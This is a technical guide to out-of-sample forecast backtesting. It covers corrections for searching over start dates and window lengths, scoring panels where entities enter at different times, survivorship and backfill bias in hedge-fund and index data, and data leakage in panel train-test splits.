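Their remedy is to treat the smallest p-value, $p_{\min}$, as a test statistic and find its distribution by simulation. With one extra predictor, $p_{\min}$ must fall below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level, and below 2.9% at the 10% level. This protects against a search of every split in the range, but someone who tried only one split and got a p-value of 3% would lose a significant result by switching to the corrected test. The test applies only to comparisons of nested linear models, where the smaller model is the larger one with some coefficients set to zero.

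Hansen and Timmermann applied the test to monthly returns on the S&P 500 from 1926 to 2010. The benchmark forecast was the historical average return. A competing model added the default spread, the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds. They tried every start date from July 1934 to May 2002.

The result depended heavily on the start date. Starts between the early 1950s and the early 1970s consistently gave p-values below 5% or 10%, while earlier and later starts gave no significant evidence. The model did better in test periods that included the early 1970s, which fits earlier findings that returns were unusually predictable after the first oil shock. The smallest p-value was 3.4%. A researcher who happened to choose that start date would have reported a significant result, but after correction it is not significant even at the 10% level.

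A second model used the dividend yield (the past year's dividends divided by the current price) and did much better. Its smallest p-value was below 0.1%, low enough to remain significant after the correction. The evidence was strongest for start dates in the mid-1930s and from the late 1990s onwards.

The inflation application used data from 1960 to 2007 and tested whether four summary measures of 131 economic variables improved on a forecast from the last two months of inflation. The p-value was close to one for the earliest start dates, in 1973, but below 10% for starts between 1980 and 1982, after the Federal Reserve changed its monetary policy in 1979. A researcher who started in the early 1980s might well have concluded that the extra variables helped.

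Hansen and Timmermann conclude that the result is not significant at the 5% level after correction. This seems right, although some of the printed numbers conflict. They give the smallest p-value as both 2.3% and 1.8%. They also print a threshold of 0.1% for four extra predictors, but their simulated rejection rates imply a threshold just under 1%. Both p-values are above both thresholds. When they dropped the data before 1983 to allow for the change in policy, the smallest p-value was 3.5%, which is not significant at the 10% level after correction.

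### Searching over window lengths

The length of a fixed-length window also determines the earliest possible first origin. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list studies of monthly exchange rates that used windows of 93, 120 and 216 months and note that most such studies report only one length.

In one set of simulations, each series had 200 observations and neither model was better. When all window lengths from 30 to 170 were searched, ordinary tests at the 5% level found a difference between 17.5% and 25.3% of the time, depending on the test. Clark and McCracken had observed that researchers probably try just a few splits, and that the effect of such a limited search was unclear. In these simulations, trying only five lengths still gave false positives more than 13% of the time.

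Rossi and Inoue propose two corrected tests, one using the largest test statistic across all the window lengths tried and the other using the average. When comparing two non-nested models, the largest statistic must exceed 2.75 to be significant at the 5% level, instead of the usual 1.96 for a single window. They recommend trying windows from 15% to 85% of the sample, or 9 to 51 months in a 60-month series.

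Searching across several windows can strengthen the evidence even after correcting for the search, because a single window may miss a predictor that worked only for part of the period. Rossi and Inoue tested two economic models of exchange rates against a random walk, using monthly data from 1973 to 2008 for up to ten countries. With a 120-month window, each model was significantly better for only two countries. The corrected tests found much more evidence of predictability, mostly at shorter windows, which suggests that the relationships were changing.

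Rossi and Inoue warn about searching over many pairs of countries and models. A significant result from the corrected test also doesn't show which window to use for the next forecast. *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) addresses that separate problem for models whose coefficients drift.

### Showing every start date

Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, suggest plotting the results for every possible start date. They studied 21 predictors of the equity premium, the return on stocks minus the return on a safe asset, and drew one graph for each. The horizontal axis is the start of the test period, from 5% to 95% of the way through the data. For each start, the graph shows the p-value and the percentage by which the model reduced squared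 error relative to the historical average.

The graphs show that the results change with the start date, which a single test would miss. The Treasury bill rate beat the historical average for start dates up to about 1970 and for none after that. The dividend-to-price ratio was a significant predictor for many start dates before 1973 and again from the late 1990s to about 2002, but not in between or afterward. Yet for most start dates its forecasts had larger squared errors than the historical average. The test adjusts for the error in estimating the extra coefficient, so a significant result does not mean that the forecasts were more accurate.

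To get one result per predictor, Kolev and Karapandza also take the average and the maximum of the test statistic over all start dates. They find the critical values by bootstrap, using the original data to generate artificial series with no predictability and repeating the whole calculation on each. Only four of the 21 predictors were significant at the 5% level on the average, and two of those four were also significant on the maximum. Chance alone would produce about one significant predictor on each test.

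The formulas behind the earlier tests can give too many false positives when a predictor changes very slowly and its movements are closely tied to movements in returns, as is the case for many financial predictors. Kolev and Karapandza's bootstrap reduces this problem. In simulations of a predictor like the dividend-to-price ratio, with 1,020 months of data, Rossi and Inoue's average and maximum tests gave false positives 9.8% and 13.3% of the time at a nominal 5% level. The bootstrap tests gave them between 5.5% and 8% of the time. Kolev and Karapandza expect Hansen and Timmermann's test to have the same problem, but they did not simulate it.

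The two approaches give the same results where they overlap. In the bootstrap tests, which use nearly the same stock data, the dividend yield is again significant and the default spread is not.

The drawback of the bootstrap is that it takes a lot of computing time. Kolev and Karapandza used 9,999 artificial series per predictor, which is feasible for a regression with one predictor. A monthly backtest with 120 origins would need about 1.2 million fits, too many for most neural networks. The graph takes far less computing time if the tester leaves out the bootstrap and plots only the average loss differential.

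### Rules for monthly data

The first origin should come after enough months of data to estimate the model, including its seasonality. Twelve months include each calendar month only once, which isn't enough to distinguish a yearly pattern from a one-off event. Twenty-four months begin to make this possible, and 36 are safer. Estimation error makes some minimum necessary, but the choice of 24 or 36 is a convention. A model with many parameters may need many more months.

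Some studies go below this minimum. *Assessing the informative value of macroeconomic indicators for public health forecasting* (2026) includes a check that trains on 12 months at a time and tests on the next four, and another that trains on six months and tests on one. These checks show whether results hold across periods, but they are a harsh test for any seasonal model.

Scoring whole years is also a convention, but a sensible one, because it gives every calendar month equal weight. The main test period in the same paper runs for 49 months, from February 2021 to February 2025, so February counts five times and every other month four times. The imbalance is small here, but in an 18-month test half of the calendar months would count twice as much as the others. The target months should make up whole years. Chi and colleagues define their final test period this way, as the 25 years from January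 2000 to December 2024.

For a 60-month series, these rules suggest a first origin at month 24. This leaves three whole years of forecasts and satisfies Clark and McCracken's rule of thumb, which a first origin at month 36 would not satisfy.

The test period should also cover more than one economic phase. Cerqueira and colleagues mention dividing the data by business cycle to get several test periods. The stock-return results support covering several phases, since including or excluding the early 1970s changed the conclusion about the default spread. A 60-month series may contain only one phase, whatever first origin is chosen, and the tester can then only report which phase the results come from.

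Fixing the first origin before seeing any results has the strongest evidence, because the simulations directly show how much searching over start dates can distort a backtest. It also takes almost no effort and works for any model. The tester should write down the first origin, the window and the reason for choosing them before running the backtest. A date taken from an earlier study of the same series may still reflect a search done by someone else.

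Finally, the tester should show results for several start dates as well as the main one. In the 60-month example, a backtest from month 24 already contains the forecasts for starts at months 36 and 48, so showing all three only requires averaging the stored losses over different periods. If the same model has the lowest average loss each time, that is reassuring, but it doesn't count as three separate confirmations because all three averages include the last 12 months. If the best model changes with the start date, the tester could check whether the more complex model improves as its history grows, as the calendar-month example suggests.

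The model's fit to the full sample is also worth reporting. Hansen and Timmermann note in their later comment that a good backtest result is more likely to be spurious if the model fits the data poorly.

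## Choosing the start when entities enter at different times

For a single series of 60 months, month 24 is a reasonable first origin. In the six-product panel, A and B have 24 months of history by then, C has 18, D has 12, and E and F have not entered. The tester therefore has to decide both when to start scoring and which products to score at each origin.

### Four rules for the same panel

Suppose the minimum history is 24 months. The tester could start in any of these ways:

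- **Individual start:** score each product as soon as it has 24 months of history.
- **Coverage rule:** wait until a set number of products have 24 months, then score every product that has them, including those that get there later.
- **Common start:** wait until A to E all have 24 months.
- **Fixed group:** score only the products that already have 24 months at origin 24, which are A and B.

The table gives the number of scored forecasts for each product.

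| Rule | First origin | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual start | 24 | 36 | 24 | 30 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 126 |
| Coverage rule, three products | 30 | 30 | 18 | 30 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 114 |
| Coverage rule, four products | 36 | 24 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 96 |
| Common start | 48 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| Fixed group | 24 | 36 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

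The individual start measures how accurate the forecasts would have been for a shop that forecasts each product once it has two years of sales. C joins at origin 30, D at 36 and E at 48, while F never qualifies. The drawback is that the mix of products keeps changing. The scores for months 25 to 30 come from A and B alone, while those for months 37 to 48 come from four products. If the average error falls after month 36, this may be only because D is easy to forecast.

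Under a coverage rule, the tester measures accuracy on a reasonably full panel. Waiting for three products removes 12 forecasts, six each for A and B, and waiting for four removes another 18. No further product loses all its forecasts. A coverage rule makes sense if the tester wants to compare monthly averages, since an average over two products is mostly noise, or if a global model needs several series to learn from. Every threshold implies a start date, so trying several thresholds and keeping the best result is another way of searching over start dates.

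The common start compares A, C, D and E over the same 12 months, so differences between them cannot come from testing them on different months. It leaves out B, which has no sales after month 48, and excludes the first four years from testing. A large panel with constant entry and exit may have no month in which all the entities qualify.

A fixed group shows whether accuracy changes over time for the same entities. It leaves out C, D, E and F, and from month 49 it contains only A. In *A Longitudinal Framework for Predicting Nonresponse in Panel Surveys*, Kern, Weiß and Kolb (2019) used a similar rule to predict who would skip the next round of a German survey. They followed only the first cohort and included everyone still active at each round, so the group shrank from 4,888 people in February 2014 to 3,286 in August 2017.

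The individual start is the best default because it discards the least data and resembles how people use forecasts. The tester should publish the number of entities scored in each month alongside the errors. If the early months contain only a handful of entities, adding a coverage threshold is sensible.

### A coverage rule in code

Macrosynergy, a financial research company, publishes a Python package with a coverage rule for panels. The user sets a minimum number of entities, a minimum number of periods and a minimum number of input variables. The code then finds the first origin in three steps:

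1. For each entity, count the non-missing values of each input up to each date.
2. On each date, count the entities for which enough inputs have reached the minimum number of periods.
3. End the first training set on the earliest date with enough such entities.

The defaults are four entities, 500 periods and one input. These suit daily financial data, where 500 trading days are about two years. According to the Macrosynergy documentation, the user can override the rule by giving a start date. Another setting limits the length of the training data, which turns the expanding window into a fixed-length one.

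For the six products, the monthly equivalent is 24 periods with a step of one month. Suppose the only input is the product's price, which the shop knows from the first month of sale. With a minimum of three entities, the first training set ends at month 30; with four, it ends at month 36; and with five, at month 48. With a minimum of six, the code stops with an error because product F never reaches 24 months.

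However, the rule sets only the first cut. Each test set then contains every row dated in the test month, no matter how new the product is. With a start at month 30, the test sets hold 150 rows instead of the 114 in the table above. The extra 36 rows are 6 for D, 18 for E and 12 for F, including F's first month, when the training data contain no sales of F. A minimum of 24 periods therefore doesn't guarantee that every forecast has two years of the product's data behind it. To guarantee that, the tester has to count each product's history at every origin and drop the rows that fall short.

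The rule also doesn't require the values to be from consecutive months, so an entity with 24 values scattered over four years qualifies. This is a problem for a model that needs recent lags. Pesaran and colleagues used a stricter rule for consumer prices and allowed no gaps, which avoids the problem.

Another Python package, panelsplit, also splits the data by period but has a simpler starting rule. The user supplies the date column and the number of splits, and the package divides the distinct dates using scikit-learn's time-series splitter. With one-month test sets, 36 splits of a 60-month panel put the first origin at month 24, regardless of which products exist by then. A tester who wants a coverage rule has to work out the start date separately and choose the number of splits to match.

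Recent versions of panelsplit can hold out whole entities as well as later periods. For example, two cuts in time and three groups of countries give six tests, each on countries that the model did not train on. These tests are harder than forecasting the next month for a country in the training data, and they are closer to what happens when a new entity joins the panel.

Software designed for equal histories can fail on an unbalanced panel. When a user reported a "series too short" error in Nixtla's mlforecast library, someone replied in the support thread that every series needs more observations than the number of test windows multiplied by the forecast horizon. With 36 one-month windows, every product would need more than 36 months of data, so both E (which has exactly 36) and F would cause the error.

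The user described a shop with products launched 52 weeks, 12 weeks and one week ago, and correctly argued that the newest product should not prevent a test dated 12 weeks ago, because it did not exist then. The fix discussed in the thread was to drop the short series and test the rest, but in the six-product panel that would discard E even for the last year, when it has the required 24 months. It is better to exclude a product only at the origins where it is ineligible.

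### Why the cuts follow the calendar

Lining up the products by age, so that every model forecasts a product's 25th month from its first 24, would make the histories equally long but would leak later data into a global model. A's 25th month is month 25 of the panel, while E's is month 49. A global model trained on the first 24 months of every product would therefore use E's sales from months 25 to 48 to forecast A's sales in month 25. Any shock that both products shared in month 25 would leak into the forecast.

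Cutting all entities at the same calendar date keeps data from after the origin out of the training set. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* uses the same dated origins for all 38 of its houses. The splitter in sklego's *Model Selection* measures its windows in days or months instead of rows, since rows at the same position can belong to different dates.

The calendar seems to matter less when the dates of the series are not aligned. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest that a fixed origin may be enough for forecasting competitions of this kind, such as M3 and M4. Presumably this is because the final months of the series fall in different years, so one bad month cannot distort the whole test. This reasoning holds for local models, but a global model could still learn about a shock from a series that ends in 2010 and use it to forecast one that ends in 2008.

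Age is still useful for reporting. The tester makes all the forecasts at dated origins, stores them, then groups the errors by how long each entity had been in the panel. This is worthwhile when entities enter often or when something tends to happen early on, such as a burst of sales after a launch.

For some questions, age is the natural time axis. *MoTime* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains eight forecasting datasets, one of which tracks the popularity of 26,612 news articles in 20-minute steps from publication. This suits studies of how attention builds in the first hours. Even here, the training articles should have been published before the test articles, because a big news event can affect many articles at once.

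An entity may be older than its history in the data. Product A has sales from month 1 of the panel, but it may already have been on sale for ten years by then. Unless the true launch dates are known, the tester should label the groups by months of observed history.

### Newcomers

A minimum history of 24 months makes sense for a local model with a yearly pattern. A global model needs much less, because it can apply what it has learned from other products. It could forecast F after one month of sales, or even before launch if it was trained to use price and product category. Forecasting with little or no history is called cold-start forecasting. Applying the 24-month minimum to every model would leave out the forecasts where a global model may help most.

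*A multi-series framework for demand forecasts in E-commerce* (Garnier and Belletoile, 2019) compares a global XGBoost model with an industry method that forecasts each product separately. It uses weekly sales of 99,305 products from the French online shop Cdiscount, many of which were on sale for only a short time. Over all the products tested, the global model's root mean squared error was about 10% lower. For products with 10 weeks of history, it was 42.5% lower, and this advantage shrank as products got older.

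The figure for young products is noisy because few products were that age and the test covered Black Friday, Christmas and the winter sales. Garnier and Belletoile also removed the first six weeks of each product's life because the industry method could not forecast them. This makes the comparison fair for the remaining weeks, but it excludes the weeks when a shop using the industry method would have had no forecast.

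Global models don't always do well on entities that enter late. Janssens, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *TMAML*, trained a neural network to adapt to short histories. They tested it on daily sales from two retailers and on hourly electricity use, with between zero and seven blocks of history per series. For each series, the naive forecast was a set of quantiles from its available history, or from all the training series if it had no history.

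Janssens and colleagues compared the special network with this naive forecast in 16 tests. The network was significantly more accurate in two, significantly less accurate in four, and tied in ten. It beat the same network with ordinary training in 11 of the 16 tests and lost to it in one. Ordinary global training therefore seems to prepare a network poorly for newcomers, at least with the small training sets that Janssens and colleagues deliberately used. Learning was easier for Garnier and Belletoile's model because it had data on 99,305 products.

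Longarini, Rongoni and colleagues (2026), in *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories*, started scoring on the first day. They forecast the daily output of 440 solar power sites as if each had just opened. To replace the missing history, they calculated what each site would probably have produced in past weather. They gave this artificial history to five pretrained forecasting models and to simpler methods, including Prophet, a statistical model fitted to each site separately.

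The table shows the average absolute error over the first year for three of the methods, in kilowatt-hours per day for each kilowatt of capacity.

| Model | Whole year forecast on day zero | Forecasts every 15 days, with real output added |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.630 | 1.425 |
| Prophet | 1.006 | 1.007 |
| TabPFN-TS (pretrained) | 1.016 | 0.514 |

On day zero, the pretrained model was no better than Prophet. Once real output arrived, the pretrained model's error fell by half while Prophet's stayed the same, so part of the pretrained model's lead comes from Prophet not using the new data. The second column also covers shorter horizons than the first, and every forecast used the actual future weather, which no operator would have. Still, requiring at least 12 months of history would have excluded this entire test, including the finding that the pretrained model had no advantage on day zero.

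Both of these studies simulated new entrants by hiding the earlier history of established series. A solar panel probably behaves much the same in its first year as in its fifth, but sales of a new toy often start from nothing and then rise quickly or collapse. Panel data with real entry dates therefore give better evidence about launches.

### Reporting by length of history

The best solution is to forecast every entity a model can handle and report errors separately by length of history. Starting the six-product backtest at origin 24 with no minimum history gives 180 forecasts.

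| Months of history at the origin | Forecasts | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 24 or more | 126 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 12 to 23 | 30 | C, D, E |
| 1 to 11 | 22 | E, F |
| None | 2 | E, F |

A 24-month minimum therefore leaves out 54 forecasts, or 30% of the total. The two forecasts with no history are for the launch months of E and F. They count as real forecasts only if the shop knew at the time that the launches were coming. If it didn't, just including E at origin 24 uses information from the future.

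The main comparison between local and global models can still use the 126 forecasts that every model can make. The seasonal naive forecast is unavailable for products with less than 12 months of history, so their benchmark has to be simpler, such as last month's value or the average for similar products. Differences between the groups may also come from the products in them.

*Comparison Analysis of Facebook's Prophet, Amazon's DeepAR+ and CNN-QR Algorithms* (2021) already reports separate results for items with a short sales history. Amazon's two methods, which learn from all the items together, were about as accurate on these items as on those with longer histories. Zhou and colleagues test short histories and no history separately, because a model with no history has to rely entirely on descriptions, images and similar information. In some of their datasets, adding such information helped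 particularly with short series.

### Survivors

Under any rule, eligibility at an origin must depend only on what was known at that origin. People often break this requirement while cleaning the data, before the backtest begins. Keeping only complete series would leave just A in the six-product panel. Keeping products with at least 48 months of data would drop E, although nobody at origin 48 could know whether E would last that long. Keeping products still on sale in month 60 would drop B and its 24 valid forecasts because of something that happened after all of them were made.

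Requiring a long history from every entity leaves only survivors, which are usually not typical. About 47% of hedge funds never reach their fifth anniversary (Getmansky, Lee and Lo, 2015, *Hedge Funds*). Requiring 60 complete months from every fund would therefore exclude nearly half of them, many of which closed because they did badly.

This can change which model wins. Suppose 80 of 100 firms grow by 2% a month and survive, while the other 20 shrink by 5% a month and eventually leave. One model forecasts 2% growth for every firm, and the naive forecast is no change. Ignoring noise, the squared errors in percentage points of growth are:

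| | Growth model | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 80 survivors | 0 | 4 |
| 20 firms that leave | 49 | 25 |
| All 100 firms | 9.8 | 8.2 |

The growth model is perfect on the survivors and worse than naive on the panel as it really was. (This assumes one month in which all 100 firms are present. The weights would change as firms left.)

In the survey study, the organisers removed anyone who missed three rounds in a row. If Kern and colleagues had kept only the people still active in August 2017, they would have lost a third of the group. That third included everyone removed for not responding, who were the people the models were supposed to identify.

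Ranse (2026), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, measured survivorship bias in an index of smaller Indian companies between 2016 and 2025. Investing equally in the 252 companies that belonged to the index at the end would have returned 26.17% a year. Investing equally in all 1,437 companies that had ever belonged to it would have returned 21.23%, or 4.94 percentage points less.

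Most of the companies that left had not failed. Of the 1,437, about 16% disappeared from the stock exchange, 33% became too large for the index and 33% became too small. Leaving out the successful companies should have lowered the survivors' average return, but leaving out the others evidently had a larger effect. The direction of the bias therefore depends on why entities leave, and could be reversed in another panel.

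The size of Ranse's estimate is somewhat uncertain. The stock exchange doesn't publish past membership lists, so Ranse reconstructed them by ranking companies on the value of shares traded, as a substitute for company size. The ranking selects only 250 companies per quarter, so it can't have matched all 252 current members, as Ranse reports. The larger portfolio also seems to include companies in years when they were outside the index. A proper comparison would hold each company only while it was a member.

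Dated membership lists, where they exist, solve most of the problem. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), a study of automated stock trading, looked up index membership by trading date for six stock indices, including the S&P 500. For a Shanghai index, it had only a list from February 2025, which it applied to the whole backtest. The paper calls this its main weakness on survivorship bias, so readers can treat the Shanghai results with more suspicion.

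Even when the right entities are included, some outcomes are missing, such as B's sales for month 49. If B was discontinued, the right outcome may be zero, in which case a forecast of 120 units was 120 too high. If the shop stopped reporting B, the outcome is unknown. The tester should decide how to treat such cases before the backtest and report how many forecasts have no outcome. Dropping them without saying so tends to make models that don't predict collapses look more accurate than they are.

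### Backfilled histories

Many datasets include an entity's history from before anyone was tracking it, which is called backfilling. Backfilling biases the panel if entities are more likely to be added after doing well.

Hedge funds are the best-studied case. Funds report to commercial databases voluntarily, mainly to attract investors, and they can upload their earlier returns when they join. A fund has a reason to join if its first two years were good, but one that starts badly may close without ever appearing. In *The Fix is In*, Jorion and Schwarz (2017) studied two large databases that recorded when each fund was added, TASS and HFR, and found that about 40% of monthly returns were backfilled.

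Researchers usually deal with this by dropping the first 12 or 24 months of every fund. Jorion and Schwarz compared this with dropping everything before the date on which the fund joined the database. These are the average annual returns for funds in TASS:

| Data removed | Average annual return |
|---|---|
| None | 10.16% |
| First 12 months | 9.11% |
| First 24 months | 8.82% |
| First 36 months | 8.76% |
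| Everything before the recorded joining date | 7.03% |
| The same, after filling in missing joining dates | 5.66% |

The total bias is about 4.5 percentage points a year, and dropping each fund's first 24 months removes less than a third of it because backfilled periods vary greatly in length. The median was 16 months, but about 10% of funds had more than six years of backfilled returns. Dropping 24 months from every fund therefore removes many genuine returns and leaves most of the backfilled ones.

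Backfill is concentrated in the early years, which is the most worrying finding for a backtest. In the 2016 data, about 5% of the returns for 2015 were backfilled, compared with 41% for 2005 and 93% for 1995. The backfilled share of a given year grows over time because funds keep joining and uploading older returns. In a 2006 copy of TASS, only 6% of the 2005 returns were backfilled. A backtest with an origin in 1995 would therefore consist almost entirely of funds that were not in the database in 1995, even if every return were accurate.

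Backfill also creates false patterns by age and size, because funds tend to be young and small before they join. Without correction, the oldest funds in TASS earned 1.08 percentage points less per quarter than the youngest. The gap was still significant after dropping the first 24 months, but largely disappeared when Jorion and Schwarz used the joining date instead. The apparent advantage of small funds over large ones also vanished. Someone reporting forecast errors by length of history could be misled in the same way. The tendency of recent winners to keep winning, however, was almost as strong after the correction.

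Each entity in a panel backtest needs an entry date that records when people began to track it. Suppose someone added product C to the six-product dataset in month 40, along with its sales since month 7. Under the individual start, C would be scored from origin 30. The tester should remove the ten forecasts at origins 30 to 39 because C was not yet in the data, which reduces the total from 126 to 116. At origin 40, C has 34 months of history. The model may train on those months because they were available by then, but they could still make it too optimistic if the shop added only products that were selling well.

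Entry dates are often missing. TASS, for example, stopped recording them in March 2011 and left the field blank, and ordinary code may treat a blank as if nothing was backfilled. If old copies of the dataset exist, the tester can estimate each entity's entry date from the first copy that includes it.

Jorion and Schwarz also found an alternative for databases that number their funds in order of joining. Funds with neighbouring numbers probably joined at about the same time, so their joining date should fall within the period when all their returns overlap. In one example, the returns of five such funds overlapped only between July 2008 and January 2011. Adding the typical delay of five months to the start of the overlap gave an estimated joining date of December 2008, and the true date was late November.

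### When membership records begin

Survivorship bias and backfill bias can occur in the same panel, and correcting only one may leave most of the error. Getmansky and colleagues calculated average hedge fund returns in TASS from 1996 to 2014 under each combination of corrections.

| Funds included | With backfilled returns | Without backfilled returns |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors only | 12.6% | 11.5% |
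| Survivors and funds that left | 9.7% | 6.3% |

Adding the funds that left lowers the average by 2.9 points, and removing backfill lowers it by 1.1. Doing both lowers it by 6.3 points, which is half the original figure and much more than the 4.0 points from adding the separate effects. A likely explanation is that many of the funds that left had good returns before joining and poor ones afterwards, so their backfilled returns partly offset the poor ones.

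Getmansky and colleagues list earlier estimates of survivorship bias in hedge funds that range from 0.16 to 3 percentage points a year, and earlier estimates of backfill bias are around 1.2 to 1.4. These estimates depend on the database, the period and the correction method, so subtracting a figure estimated on one panel from the results of another is not a reliable correction.

Membership records can also determine the start date of a large monthly panel, such as Jorion and Schwarz's, which had 34,257 funds before their usual filters. TASS and HFR have kept departed funds only since 1994, so any earlier sample would contain mostly survivors. HFR did not begin recording joining dates until May 1996, so removing its backfilled returns leaves no data before that month, even though many of the funds report returns from earlier years. In a forecasting backtest on such a panel, the first origin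 should come no earlier than the month when the dataset began recording both entries and exits. The older returns can still be used for training, with the same caution as C's first 34 months.

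## Leakage through splits, features and tuning

Even when entry and exit dates are accurate, mistakes in the tester's code can pass later values to a forecast. This often happens when the tester splits the panel into training and test data.

*On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (Cerqua, Letta and Pinto, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. Temporal leakage is the use of information from later periods. Cross-sectional leakage occurs when the same entity, or a very similar one, appears in both the training and test data.

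### Four ways to split a panel

Each row of a panel dataset describes one entity in one period. Cerqua and colleagues compare four ways of dividing the rows.

| Split | What goes where | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | Most entities and all periods appear in both sets | Temporal and cross-sectional |
| Random entities | Each entity is in one set only, but all periods appear in both | Temporal |
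| Random groups of entities | As above, with related entities kept together | Temporal |
| By time | Earlier periods are for training and later ones for testing, with all entities in both | Cross-sectional |

The right split depends on what the model is for. Suppose a statistics office measures inflation only in large cities and wants to estimate it for small towns in the same years. It should split by entity, because the model will have to work on towns outside its training data but will have data from every year. If neighbouring towns resemble each other, each region should go entirely into either the training set or the test set.

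A forecaster should split the data by time. This leaves cross-sectional leakage, since the same products appear in both the training and test data, but it is harmless because anyone who forecasts product A's sales for month 37 will have A's first 36 months. Removing A from the training data would only test the model on a harder task than the real one.

The exception is forecasting for a product that has not entered yet. Testing this requires holding out whole entities as well as later periods, which panelsplit can do. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls this series-wise cross-validation. Cerqua and colleagues warn that such a split can be too restrictive for other purposes.

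A random split of rows suits neither purpose. Suppose 80% of the rows in the six-product panel go into the training data and the model is tested on A's sales in month 37. There is a 99.8% chance that the training data include month 37 for at least one of B, C, D and E, and an 80% chance that they include A's own sales in month 38.

An LSTM, a neural network that reads a series in order, usually trains on many short, overlapping sequences. If the tester builds these sequences before splitting the data, the training and test sequences share values. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compared three validation methods and found tenfold cross-validation the most vulnerable to this mistake, which lowered the measured error by more than 20.5% in some cases.

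Researchers rarely discuss these risks. Cerqua and colleagues cite nine applied studies that use machine learning on panels. None of them mentions data leakage by name, and only one explains in detail how it prevented it. (The other eight may still have avoided it.)

### Income in 3,058 US counties

Cerqua and colleagues used yearly data for 3,058 US counties from 2000 to 2019 to measure the effect of leakage on two tasks, predicting income per person and predicting whether it would fall that year. They call such a fall a recession, and it happened in about 15% of cases. The predictors included wages, employment, migration and the age of the population.

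The study's 480 models used XGBoost, random forests (which average many decision trees, each built on a random part of the data) or simple regressions. The models varied in the type of split, the size of the test set and whether they used past outcomes. Some also used predictors from the same year as the outcome, which a forecaster would not have. All the machine-learning models kept their default settings, so tuning did not affect the results.

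For recessions, the measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with a recession than to a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Random forests had an average AUC of 0.759 with temporal leakage and 0.708 without it. In a separate test of the 2009 recession, the averages were 0.692 with leakage and 0.442 without it.

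The leaky averages combine models with a random split, models with same-year predictors and models with both. Cerqua and colleagues list every result in an appendix, which makes it possible to separate them. These are the average AUCs for random forests:

| Test | Split | Earlier predictors only | Same-year predictors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years | By time | 0.708 | 0.735 |
| All years | Random rows | 0.731 | 0.812 |
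| 2009 | By time | 0.442 | 0.477 |
| 2009 | Random rows | 0.750 | 0.848 |

In the main test, either mistake alone raised the AUC by less than 0.03, but both together raised it by 0.10. A likely explanation is that a random split gives the model other counties' outcomes for the same year, so it can learn how that year's predictors and incomes moved together.

In 2009, the split accounted for almost all the difference in performance. With a split by time, the random forests ranked counties worse than chance, even when they had same-year predictors. Cerqua and colleagues conclude from this that a model that performs well on an event nobody could have foreseen probably had information from the future.

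The gap for 2009 probably overstates the effect of leakage, though. Some random splits had 4,710 test rows but only 3,058 counties, so these test sets must have included other years. A model could score well partly by telling 2009 apart from normal years, while models tested on a split by time had to rank counties within 2009. The main test has a similar problem, because the split by time tested only 2016 to 2019. The comparisons within each row of the table are cleaner because they keep the type of split the same.

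Leakage also improved the income predictions, lowering XGBoost's mean squared error by more than 17%. But leakage doesn't improve every score. In the 2009 test, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.622 without leakage and 0.551 with it. This result deserves little weight because logistic regression handled the rare recessions badly throughout.

Cerqua and colleagues also tested predictions for counties outside the training data. The average AUC for random forests was 0.753 when they held out random rows, 0.746 for whole counties and 0.711 for whole states. Nearby counties therefore seem to have supplied much of the useful information. XGBoost, however, did no worse with whole states held out than with whole counties held out.

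### How one entity's data can reveal another's future

Splitting by entity still causes temporal leakage because many entities are exposed to the same shocks. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose sales are

$$y_{i,t} = \mu_i + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{i,t},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the product's normal level, $\lambda_t$ is an unpredictable shock to all products in month $t$, with variance $\tau^2$, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is noise specific to the product, with variance $\sigma^2$. The best possible forecast made in advance has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2+\tau^2$. If the training data include the target month for $m$ other products, a model can use them to estimate the shock, and the expected squared error can fall to

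$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2\tau^2}{\sigma^2+m\tau^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 100$ and $\tau^2 = 50$, the expected error is 150 without leakage. Leakage from three other products lowers it to 120, and leakage from 200 lowers it to about 100.5. The leakage is therefore worse in a large panel, because the average of many products gives a near-exact estimate of the shock.

These figures assume that the model has the correct normal level for every product and makes the best use of the other values. The model must also be able to link rows from the same month, for example through a date column, an interest rate or the average sales of all products.

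*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) calls this indirect leakage and gives the example of the DAX and the S&P 500, the main German and American stock indices. They often move together, so training on one index's values from the test period gives the model information about the other, even if the other is not in the training data.

### Folds that don't line up

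A fold is a training set and its test data. If entities start or end on different dates, software that counts rows instead of reading dates can put different months in the same fold.

tsibble, an R package for time series, has a function called `stretch_tsibble` that builds expanding training sets. The source code handles each series separately. It puts the series' first rows into fold 1, with the number set by the user, and adds more rows for each later fold. If a series doesn't have more rows than the starting number, the code stops with an error.

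With a starting size of 24 rows, the function stops at product F, which has only 12. After the tester removes F, the first fold looks like this:

| Product | Months in the training data | Month to forecast | Training rows from month 25 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 24 | 25 | 0 |
| B | 1 to 24 | 25 | 0 |
| C | 7 to 30 | 31 | 6 |
| D | 13 to 36 | 37 | 12 |
| E | 25 to 48 | 49 | 24 |

This lines up the products by age, so a global model would again use E's sales up to month 48 to forecast A's month 25. Of the 120 training rows, 42 are from after A's forecast origin. Three of those are from month 25, so in the example above A's expected squared error could fall by 20%. The problem continues in later folds because every series moves forward at the same pace.

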